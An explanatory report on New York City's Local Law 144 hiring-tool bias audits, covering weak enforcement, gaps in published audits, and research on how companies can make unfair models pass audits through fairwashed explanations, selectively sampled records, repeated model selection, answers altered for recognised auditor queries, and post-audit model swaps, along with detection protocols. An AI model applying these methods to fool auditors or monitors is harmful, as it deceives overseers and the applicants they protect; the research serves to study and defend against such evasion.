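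The choice of employers probably pushed the figures up. Wright and colleagues started with employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, then added popular internship providers and employers from a pilot search, which had found 14 employers with posted reports. If all 14 were on the final list of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, more than half of the 18 that the study counted. Probably fewer than 5% of ordinary employers in the city had posted reports. The students searched only about four months after enforcement began, so the figures may not hold for later years. They also may not hold for shops and warehouses, because Cornell graduates tend to take professional jobs.

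The nonprofit Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the students had not found. The last said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot find an employer's bias audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. An employer in null compliance may or may not have broken the law.

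They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website, and the website doesn't show which one applies. The employer may not use an AEDT, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which is lawful if the employer is right. It may have emailed its notices, which is also lawful but doesn't excuse a missing audit report. It may have put its documents somewhere hard to find. The other three reasons are that it has never heard of the law, that it is still looking for an auditor, or that it has an audit and prefers to keep it private. An employer that uses a covered tool in any of those three situations is breaking the law.

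This is why the study can count observed compliance but cannot give a rate of violation. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. If the law covered all 267, only 5% of covered employers had posted one. If it covered 28, including those 14, half had, and if it covered only those 14, all of them had. The law may not have covered even all 14, since cautious employers sometimes post audits that it doesn't require. One employer in the study posted a report beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT.

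The 26 replies are inconclusive because fewer than 7% of the employers responded, those with something to hide had little reason to, and each respondent judged for itself whether the law applied to it. If the replies were accurate and representative, the law would apply to roughly one employer in nine, and the 5% posting rate would look much less like widespread noncompliance.

Employers that stop using the tools are also hard to identify. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had dropped them, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers consider whether they need the software. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because nobody audits the people who would read the résumés instead.

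### Why an employer might hide an audit

Some of the missing audits seem to exist. Wright and colleagues report that several auditing firms interviewed by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet nearly all the impact ratios in the posted reports were above 0.8. This would be expected if employers posted good results and withheld bad ones, but the auditors did not say how many clients had done so. Wright and colleagues found one possible case, an employer that had taken its report offline before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not respond to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

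Lawyers might well advise a client to withhold a bad result. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants and the EEOC evidence that they would otherwise have to open a case to obtain, and posting it doesn't protect the employer from a discrimination claim. Withholding the result can bring a fine under Local Law 144 of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 for a single violation lasting a year. The total could be much higher, because the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

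Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, but the case they cite cost less than a year of maximum fines. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants, settled with the EEOC for $365,000 in 2023. A better argument is that an employer that sees a 1% chance of paying a full year's maximum fines would expect to lose only $5,475 by hiding its audit, and a small risk of a lawsuit could easily cost it more. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its part of the four-fifths guidelines may reduce the federal risk, but applicants could still sue under other laws.

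### Audits without the vendor's data

Employers willing to comply may struggle to get the data, because the law puts the duty on them but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor had been the only adversary, and that the auditor had needed to be aggressive to get the data. Others said that nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. HireVue and pymetrics, by contrast, controlled their own systems and could give an auditor access if they chose to.

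Auditors also depend on their clients for an honest sample. The same auditor said that the city's guidance barely mentioned how to choose the data, and that in bad faith "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so. Another said that some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results looked bad. An audit with good early results might therefore never go beyond the smaller set.

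Interviewees described some practices that go against the city's guidance. Auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names. One client had no data on gender, so it assumed half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population. If the client assigned gender labels at random, both groups would have had about the same selection rate, however biased the tool was. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, although under the guidance an auditor who works for the employer is not independent. An employer that posted such an audit would have counted among the 18.

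### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The state auditors called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Operators at 311, the city's complaint line, misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about AEDTs, and those calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

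The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the public posting. They noted that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 violations are unproven, and one company could account for several.

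The 32 companies came from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The state auditors therefore found problems among companies that had at least posted something, and their review doesn't show how many covered employers had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But under null compliance, the department would see no such evidence even if violations were common. In its guidance, the department asks anyone who complains to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know either, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behave.

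According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to direct complaints properly, to check that companies renew their audits each year, and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help investigators apply the "substantially assist" test, because they could ask recruiters how they use a score. But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

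Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department's reply supports the auditors' reading better, since the department blamed a shortage of resources, not a lack of legal authority.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to list the AEDTs they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and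 protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, that would mean questioning employers that have posted nothing, which the department had declined to do systematically before he arrived.

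## What do the published New York audits leave out?

A posted audit can meet every requirement of Local Law 144 and still reveal little about how an employer's software treats applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The paper defines a report as what one organization posted about one vendor's tools in one year, and an audit as the results for one tool and one job position. Most of the gaps it describes seem lawful, because the city's rules leave many choices about data to employers, vendors and auditors.

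### Finding the audits

The city apparently keeps no public collection of the audits, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours looking for them. They read careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, searched auditors' websites, and compared lists with other researchers. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, including vendors that had posted audits of their own tools. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

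Some audits disappeared during the search. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers started saving permanent copies, but still had to drop one report that vanished before they could check their data against it. The city's rules require a summary of only the most recent audit, so overwriting an old one is generally lawful, but it prevents applicants from seeing whether a tool's results have worsened.

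The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other organizations may have skipped the yearly audit, stopped using the tool, or posted a new report that the researchers missed. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they may not have added new evidence.

### Whose applicants the auditors counted

The city defines historical data as data from an employer's use of the tool on real candidates, and test data as any other data. Of the reports, 75% were based on historical data and 16% on test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9%.

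Test data can be informative, for example when an auditor runs realistic résumés through the tool. But some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, as ConductorAI did in a 2024 audit for a company called Landed. The tool had no part in producing these scores, so any bias in it could not affect the result. With 1,000 invented applicants in each of two groups, random scores would produce an impact ratio below 0.8 less than once in 100,000 times. In an audit of a HackerRank image-analysis tool, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. The tool may treat the groups alike, or the auditor may have built the data in a way that guaranteed the result.

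The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection chose not to set requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". An employer may use test data only if it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but the department lets the auditor decide how much historical data is enough. The phrase gives the auditor little guidance, since statistical significance applies to differences in data rather than to audits.

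Auditors may pool historical data from several employers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records to the pool, but the rule sets no minimum share. Suppose an employer contributes records of 100 men and 100 women, and its tool selected 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Its own impact ratio for women is 0.5. If the other employers in the pool contribute records of 4,900 men and 4,900 women, and selected half of each, the pooled selection rates are 50.2% for men and 49.6% for women, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.99. An employer may choose a pooled audit over one based only on its own applicants even if it has three years of its own data.

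Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a posted audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results that appear more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that probably included results from the same analyses. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, the firm where Timko and Schmidt work, and all but one involved HireVue. The cause could be pooled data, a shared audit or coincidence. A reader who saw the same favorable ratio on four employers' websites might take it for four separate findings, when it could be a single calculation.

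Auditors may also restrict the data to certain places or periods. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law permits this if the summary discloses it. Population figures in some audits led Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, to suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, and recommend that auditors use only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

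### How many results fall below 0.8

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

The 53% figure is compatible with *Null Compliance*, whose 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. The 96% is a share of individual ratios, while the 53% is a share of audits that contain at least one low ratio. A full audit can contain 20 ratios besides those of the most-selected groups, which are always 1. If each of the 20 had an independent 4% chance of being low, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor and a critic could therefore each quote one of the two results accurately about the same set of audits. The comparison is rough, because real ratios are not independent (the same applicants count in several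 of them) and the two studies covered different periods.

A single low ratio can also be weak evidence. One of the hypothetical audits that the city printed in its rules as examples would count towards the 53%, but its only ratio below 0.8 is the one for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

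The auditor could have left that ratio out, because the 17 women make up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this exemption excludes the groups most vulnerable to bias. They are right that it often affects Indigenous applicants, but the auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. The exemption is also a poor safeguard against small samples. In the city's other model audit, with only 168 applicants, a group of four exceeds 2% and the auditor must include it. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, large enough to give a reliable result.

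Some auditors also calculated the ratio differently from the rules. Under the city's formula no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these were DCI audits of HireVue tools. In them, DCI described a method of combining data that sometimes made the comparator a group other than the most-selected one. A lower comparator raises every ratio. If the highest selection rate is 60%, a group selected at 40% has a ratio of 0.67. The same group has a ratio of 0.8, and passes, if the comparator is a group selected at 50%.

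### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. The summary must include the number of people left out, but it doesn't have to include how many of them the tool selected.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change each ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected them all and highest when it selected them all:

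*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the top group's rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. Take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, in an audit where 20 people have no recorded group and the top group's rate is 0.5:

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All 20 in this group, all rejected | 45 ÷ 120 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
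| All 20 in this group, all selected | 65 ÷ 120 = 0.542 | 1.08 |

The upper bound exceeds 1 because the calculation holds the other group's rate at 0.5, although this group would now have the highest rate.

By this method, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Each bound is the worst case for one group, calculated as if every unidentified applicant belonged to that group and the tool rejected them all. The calculation is repeated for each group, although the same 20 people can't belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario is unlikely and present the bounds as a demonstration.

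They also tried assuming that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. If the group in the example made up a quarter of the known applicants, it would receive five of the 20, and its bounds would narrow to 0.86 and 0.95. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The researchers doubt this assumption too, because earlier work suggested to them that people with missing data seldom resemble the rest. Both percentages also include ratios that were already below 0.8 as reported. Neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased, but the 28% is enough to show that a reported pass often depends on people the auditor did not count.

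Employers and vendors could remove much of this uncertainty, because they normally know whether the tool selected each unidentified applicant. If the summary in the example showed that the tool had selected nine of the 20, the possible range would shrink from 0.75–1.08 to 0.81–0.99. The group would then pass the four-fifths rule whatever the unidentified applicants' race or sex, provided the top group's rate stayed at 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require these figures.

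### The median and the real cut-off

For scoring tools, the city's metric compares the share of each group that scores above the median, as if the employer advanced the top half of applicants. An employer with 1,000 applicants and ten interview slots will use a much higher cut-off, and the groups' pass rates may be quite different at that level.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two groups whose scores have the same average but a different spread. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with an average of 50, and the standard deviations are 8 and 12. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio at the median is 1. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 advances about 10.6% of the first group and 20.2% of the second, a ratio of 0.52.

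They then tested real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Checking each model by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, using the median instead of the company's cut-off changed whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8, and in three of those four the low ratio appeared only at the cut-off. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, one model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

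This is modest evidence. The two methods agreed in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and one of the three misses was a matter of rounding (a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off). But the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the methods should agree best. The authors worked for Holistic AI, which conducted about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they were criticizing a metric their own firm had to use. They propose measures that average over every possible cut-off, but accept that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should test there.

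### An audit of a whole hiring process

A Local Law 144 audit covers one tool, although a tool is usually only one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports an audit of the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, then choose whom to shortlist for the employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

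Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But shortlisting varied with the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
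| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, the ratio was 1.01. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, though they make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this, because a selection rate can't be calculated for a group with no applicants.

The audit can't show what caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not include gender. Even the agency had no access to TalentClue's matching method. The figure for overall hiring is also less reliable because the agency does not systematically record what employers do with its shortlists. Galdón-Clavell discloses that the terms of the audit's funding limited its scope to bias and fairness.

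Galdón-Clavell, who also founded Eticas, goes too far in arguing that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. A New York audit would measure selection at the stage where the employer used the tool, rather than simply compare registrations with hires. In Barcelona, the shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, when the agency shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates. That implies a ratio between the two rates of around 0.7, which a yearly audit of shortlisting could have caught. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points and the ratio was probably above 0.8, so a later audit would have missed the disparities in particular kinds of job.

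Local Law 144 might not cover such a system, because Barcelona's analysts search a bank of registered job seekers who have not applied for a specific position. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of who uses those filters.

### What the rules allow

Many of the practices in the New York audits are lawful under some conditions and not others:

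| Practice | Lawful if | Unlawful if |
|---|---|---|
| Using test data | The employer has too little historical data, and the summary explains why and describes the test data | The employer has enough historical data |
| Relying on other employers' data | The employer added its own records, or has never used the tool | The employer has used the tool but added nothing |
| Omitting a small group's ratio | The group is under 2% of the data, and the summary gives a reason and the group's size and rate | The summary leaves those details out |
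| Leaving out people of unknown race or sex | The summary says how many | The summary gives no number |

An audit based on random scores can therefore be lawful if the employer had little data and the summary describes the method. Yet an employer can break the rules by leaving out a detail as minor as the date it began using the tool, which Gerchick and colleagues could not find for 86% of the audits. Some of those omissions may not be violations, because vendors posted some of the audits and the duty falls on employers. The rules don't require the job position, which was missing from 62% of the audits, even though it would help an applicant far more than knowing when the employer began using the tool.

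The state auditors found their 17 potential violations in much the same pool of companies, because the city used the American Civil Liberties Union list that Gerchick's team built. The two reviews therefore support each other less than two independent samples would.

Neither a lawful gap nor a violation is good evidence that a company meant to mislead. An employer gains little by hiding a start date, and data on race can be missing because applicants declined to state it. To show intent, an investigator would need something like a draft audit with worse results, or messages about which data to leave out. The published summaries contain neither, so readers cannot tell from them whether anyone chose the evidence deliberately.

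### What vendors and auditors claimed

The vendor Sense overclaimed by the two-part test for audit-washing, which doesn't depend on intent. Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An audit that did only what the law requires could not support that claim about age or disability. As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of the audit also omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any had missing data.

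Warden AI's audit of a tool from the vendor Beamery used a dashboard that marked results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", and came from test data. The ratings may have been accurate for the test, but an employer could easily assume they applied to real applicants.

BABL AI reported whether tools "passed" its audit standards, even for Eightfold's matching model, although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants the model had evaluated. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL audit that recorded any failure. Readers therefore can't tell from the published audits how hard the standard was to pass. The firm wasn't necessarily lenient, since a client that failed an audit might not have posted it.

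## Can an unfair system be made to pass a genuine test?

An unfair system can be made to pass a genuine test, at least in experiments. Readers can't tell from the published New York audits whether anyone chose the evidence deliberately, but computer scientists have worked out what a company could achieve by doing so. In their experiments, the auditor does the arithmetic correctly but misses the unfairness because the company controls the explanation, the records or the answers that the auditor relies on. Auditors can detect some of these tricks, but only with evidence the company doesn't control.

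### Explanations that hide a gap

Many AI systems are too complex for anyone to read, so a company may explain one by offering a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short list of if-then rules. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could abuse this. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a system respects ethical values. In the form they studied, the company looks for an explanation that agrees with the system on most cases while showing less unfairness. They measure both properties:

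fidelity = cases where the explanation and the system agree ÷ all cases

unfairness = the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates

Suppose a system accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its unfairness, measured as the difference in acceptance rates, is 0.2. The company explains the system with a set of rules that would reject ten of the accepted men and accept ten of the rejected women. Under these rules, 50 people in each group would be accepted, so the measured unfairness is zero. The rules match the system's decisions in 180 of the 200 cases, so their fidelity is 0.9. When the groups are the same size, a company can hide the whole gap in acceptance rates by misdescribing a share of cases half as large as the gap.

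In practice, the company needs simple rules that mostly match its system's decisions but differ in ways that make the system look fairer. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that generates many rule lists and scores each on its disagreement with the system, its unfairness and its length. They tried it on two systems of their own. The first predicted which people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Among the rule lists that at least halved the unfairness, the best agreed with the system on 90.8% of decisions and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the system. The second predicted which defendants in Florida would reoffend. The best such list for that system reduced the unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080, but it agreed with the system on only 74.8% of decisions, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

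Explaining a single decision is easier because the rules only have to match that decision and look fair among similar people. LaundryML produced such rules for all 2,634 women it was tried on in the census data, with no unfairness left in any explanation.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the work on four datasets and several kinds of system. They found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the system, with fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on Taiwanese credit card data. The credit card result is weak evidence because the acceptance gaps in that data were only two or three percentage points to begin with.

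The fairwashed explanations worked about as well on people whose data the company had not used to build them, and often on other systems too. One explanation that agreed with a neural network 95% of the time agreed with three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. An auditor therefore can't count on exposing a fairwashed explanation by testing it on new people or by waiting for the company to update its system.

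### Detecting a fairwashed explanation

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look at where the explanation makes its mistakes. An honest explanation should err at about the same rate for both groups. A fairwashed one has to err in opposite directions, against the favored group and for the other. Here is the earlier example, next to an honest explanation that also differs from the system on 20 cases:

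| | Honest explanation | Fairwashed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Men it accepts (system: 60) | 58 | 50 |
| Women it accepts (system: 40) | 42 | 50 |
| Accepted men it would also accept | 54 of 60 (90%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Accepted women it would also accept | 36 of 40 (90%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Rejected men it would accept | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Rejected women it would accept | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

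The detector FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between the groups' error rates into a single number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold.

The honest explanation in the table also understates the gap, showing 0.16 instead of 0.2. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when an imperfect explanation errs equally for both groups:

gap shown = system's gap × (share of accepted people it also accepts − share of rejected people it accepts)

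In the example, that is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. An auditor who treated every understated gap as fairwashing would accuse honest companies, so the threshold has to allow for some error.

Shamsabadi and colleagues call their detector robust, but a company that knows about it can use that leeway to understate how unfair its system is. One system trained on the Florida data had a gap of 0.214. With the detector's threshold set at 0.2, the company could pass with an explanation that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, half the real gap.

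The detector needs records of the people affected by the system and the decisions they received, which those people can supply without the company's help. The auditor must also be able to test the explanation on its own cases. But an auditor with those records could calculate the system's fairness gap directly and ignore the explanation. The detector is more useful for showing that a company's explanation was misleading, which is a different charge from running an unfair system.

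### Misleading samples of real records

A company can also mislead an auditor using only genuine records. Suppose the company in the example publishes 80 of its 200 decisions as proof of fairness. It picks 20 accepted men, 20 rejected men, 20 accepted women and 20 rejected women. Anyone who checks will find that the records are real and that men and women in the sample have the same 50% acceptance rate.

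An auditor may be able to detect this crude version. If the company accepts people with high incomes, a sample with too few accepted men will also have too few high-earning men, and an auditor who knows what men generally earn may notice. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes a method designed to avoid this. It still fixes how many people come from each of the four categories, but within each category it picks the records that keep the whole sample as close as possible to the company's full data.

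They tested the method on an artificial lender whose acceptance rates differed by 20 percentage points. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, and the sample showed a gap of less than 10 points. The auditor had an independent sample of 200 people and knew that income was what mattered. With the best choice of sample, the auditor's statistical tests flagged the published sample about 5% of the time, the same as their false-alarm rate on honest data. The method also worked on the Florida and census data.

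Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that such fraud is very difficult to detect. However, their auditor knew the incomes of its 200 people but not how the lender would have treated them. If it could have submitted those people's data to the lender's system and received true answers, it could have measured the gap without using the company's sample. This supports the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need, at a minimum, to run queries they choose themselves.

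*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies the same weakness for the impact ratio when the auditor calculates it from a subset of data that the company chooses and supplies. New York's auditors often work from such data.

### The best of many tries

A company that can run a test often enough may be able to pass it without tampering with anything. *D-hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing a model because it scores well on a fairness measure in a particular sample, when the result may not hold elsewhere. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that reaches statistical significance. A company can engage in discrimination-hacking without meaning to, because engineers routinely compare several models and keep the best.

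Suppose a vendor builds ten models, each of which would select 50% of men and 35% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.7. In a test on 100 men and 100 women, each model has about a one-in-five chance of passing by luck with a ratio of 0.8 or more. If the vendor tests each model on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The vendor can then give that model and its test to an auditor, who will find no error in either.

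An auditor can address this by testing the chosen model on records that weren't used to choose it. With 1,000 new men and 1,000 new women, the lucky model would pass only about once in 200 tries. The auditor needs to hold those records itself, because a company that can see them can use them to choose again. Companies can also search among fairness measures for one the model passes. An auditor can prevent this by setting the measure beforehand, as the pymetrics contract did.

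On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for general-purpose models run by LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had tested many private variants there, including 27 from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and could choose which scores to make public. Even if all 27 had been equally good, random variation would have put the best score about two standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of ten points, the best score would be about 20 points above the average, even though that variant was no better than the others.

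LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, replying that it invited every developer to submit models and that one developer's decision to run more tests did not make the leaderboard unfair to the others. Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind said that some of the figures were wrong and that Google had submitted only one Gemma 3 model for testing before release. LMArena's reply addresses equal treatment better than it addresses selection, because scores are still too high when every developer may submit 27 variants and publish only the best score.

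The score Meta published also came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. Meta had labeled the tested model an experimental chat version, and said that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customized to appeal to voters.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

Letting auditors ask their own questions creates another opening, because the company may recognise the questions. A social media company could switch to a more lenient moderation model during an announced audit and switch back afterwards. Or it could keep its system and change a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the smallest number of changes that could work:

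changes needed = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a company that exceeds the permitted gap by 0.01 can pass by changing two answers.

One defense is to check the company's answers against a second source of information about how the system really behaves, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes. On census data, the check caught the company 80% of the time when it flipped answers at random, but only 57% of the time when it shifted its scores. The second source can contain some errors, but the company must not have altered it.

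*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether they are wrong more often than a competent system's would be. A company that changes answers to look fair will usually introduce errors.

The auditor must keep the known answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always produce answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects. This check therefore doesn't protect an auditor who relies on a public dataset. It also fails if the auditor's correct answers are perfectly balanced between the groups, because changing answers to look fair then moves them towards what the auditor expects.

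Even secret answers gave only partial protection in the experiments, which used employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. A company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was recognising smiles, which is easy, the gap it could hide shrank to zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. In the other experiments, a company could still hide part of the gap however many cases the auditor used. Even an honest company's system makes more mistakes on harder tasks, so a dishonest company has more room to hide a gap. Hiring would be harder still, because nobody has an answer key showing whom an employer should have hired.

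Godinot and colleagues try to hide the questions. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of records, say 2,000.
2. The company runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
3. The auditor looks up 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that keeps the company from learning which ones.

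The auditor also plants a few records for which it already knows the system's real answer. If it plants five, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor has about a 2% chance of catching a company that changes two answers in an ordinary audit of 400. Under the new protocol, the company has to change answers throughout the pool, including some extra in case the auditor draws an unfavorable sample. By the paper's formula, 220 changes are enough to pass 95% of the time, but they raise the chance of detection to about 37%.

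That figure is probably too optimistic, because the formula gives a sufficient number of changes and fewer may be enough. If the system accepts about half of each group, a standard approximation suggests that about 85 changes would be enough, and the chance of detection would be about 16%. Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three public datasets, where the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In one dataset, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted records.

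The protocol also can't show that the company used its real system to fill in the pool. A company could run all 2,000 records through a fairer stand-in, and the auditor could detect this only from the planted records. The auditor therefore still needs to get some of the real system's answers outside the audit, for example by using the system as an ordinary customer.

### Models changed after the audit

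A company can answer all of an auditor's questions truthfully and then replace the model. Suppose the auditor checks the model's decisions about a random 100 of 200 women. If the model is flexible enough to treat each person differently, the company could later change its decisions about the other 100 without contradicting its earlier answers. This could change the share of women it accepts by up to 50 percentage points.

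*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives a way to choose questions that rule this out. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender accepts everyone above some whole-number cut-off on a 100-point credit score. Seven questions are enough to find the cut-off, since each can halve the remaining range. If the auditor also knows how men's and women's scores are distributed, it can calculate the gap in their acceptance rates, and the lender can't move the cut-off without contradicting an earlier answer. In general, the auditor keeps asking until every model that fits the answers would have nearly the same gap.

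The auditor must know what family of models the company uses and have population data that the company did not select. It must also be able to repeat its questions later without the company recognising them, or nobody will notice contradictory answers. Knowing the family may not help much with modern systems. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no choice of questions does better than random sampling.

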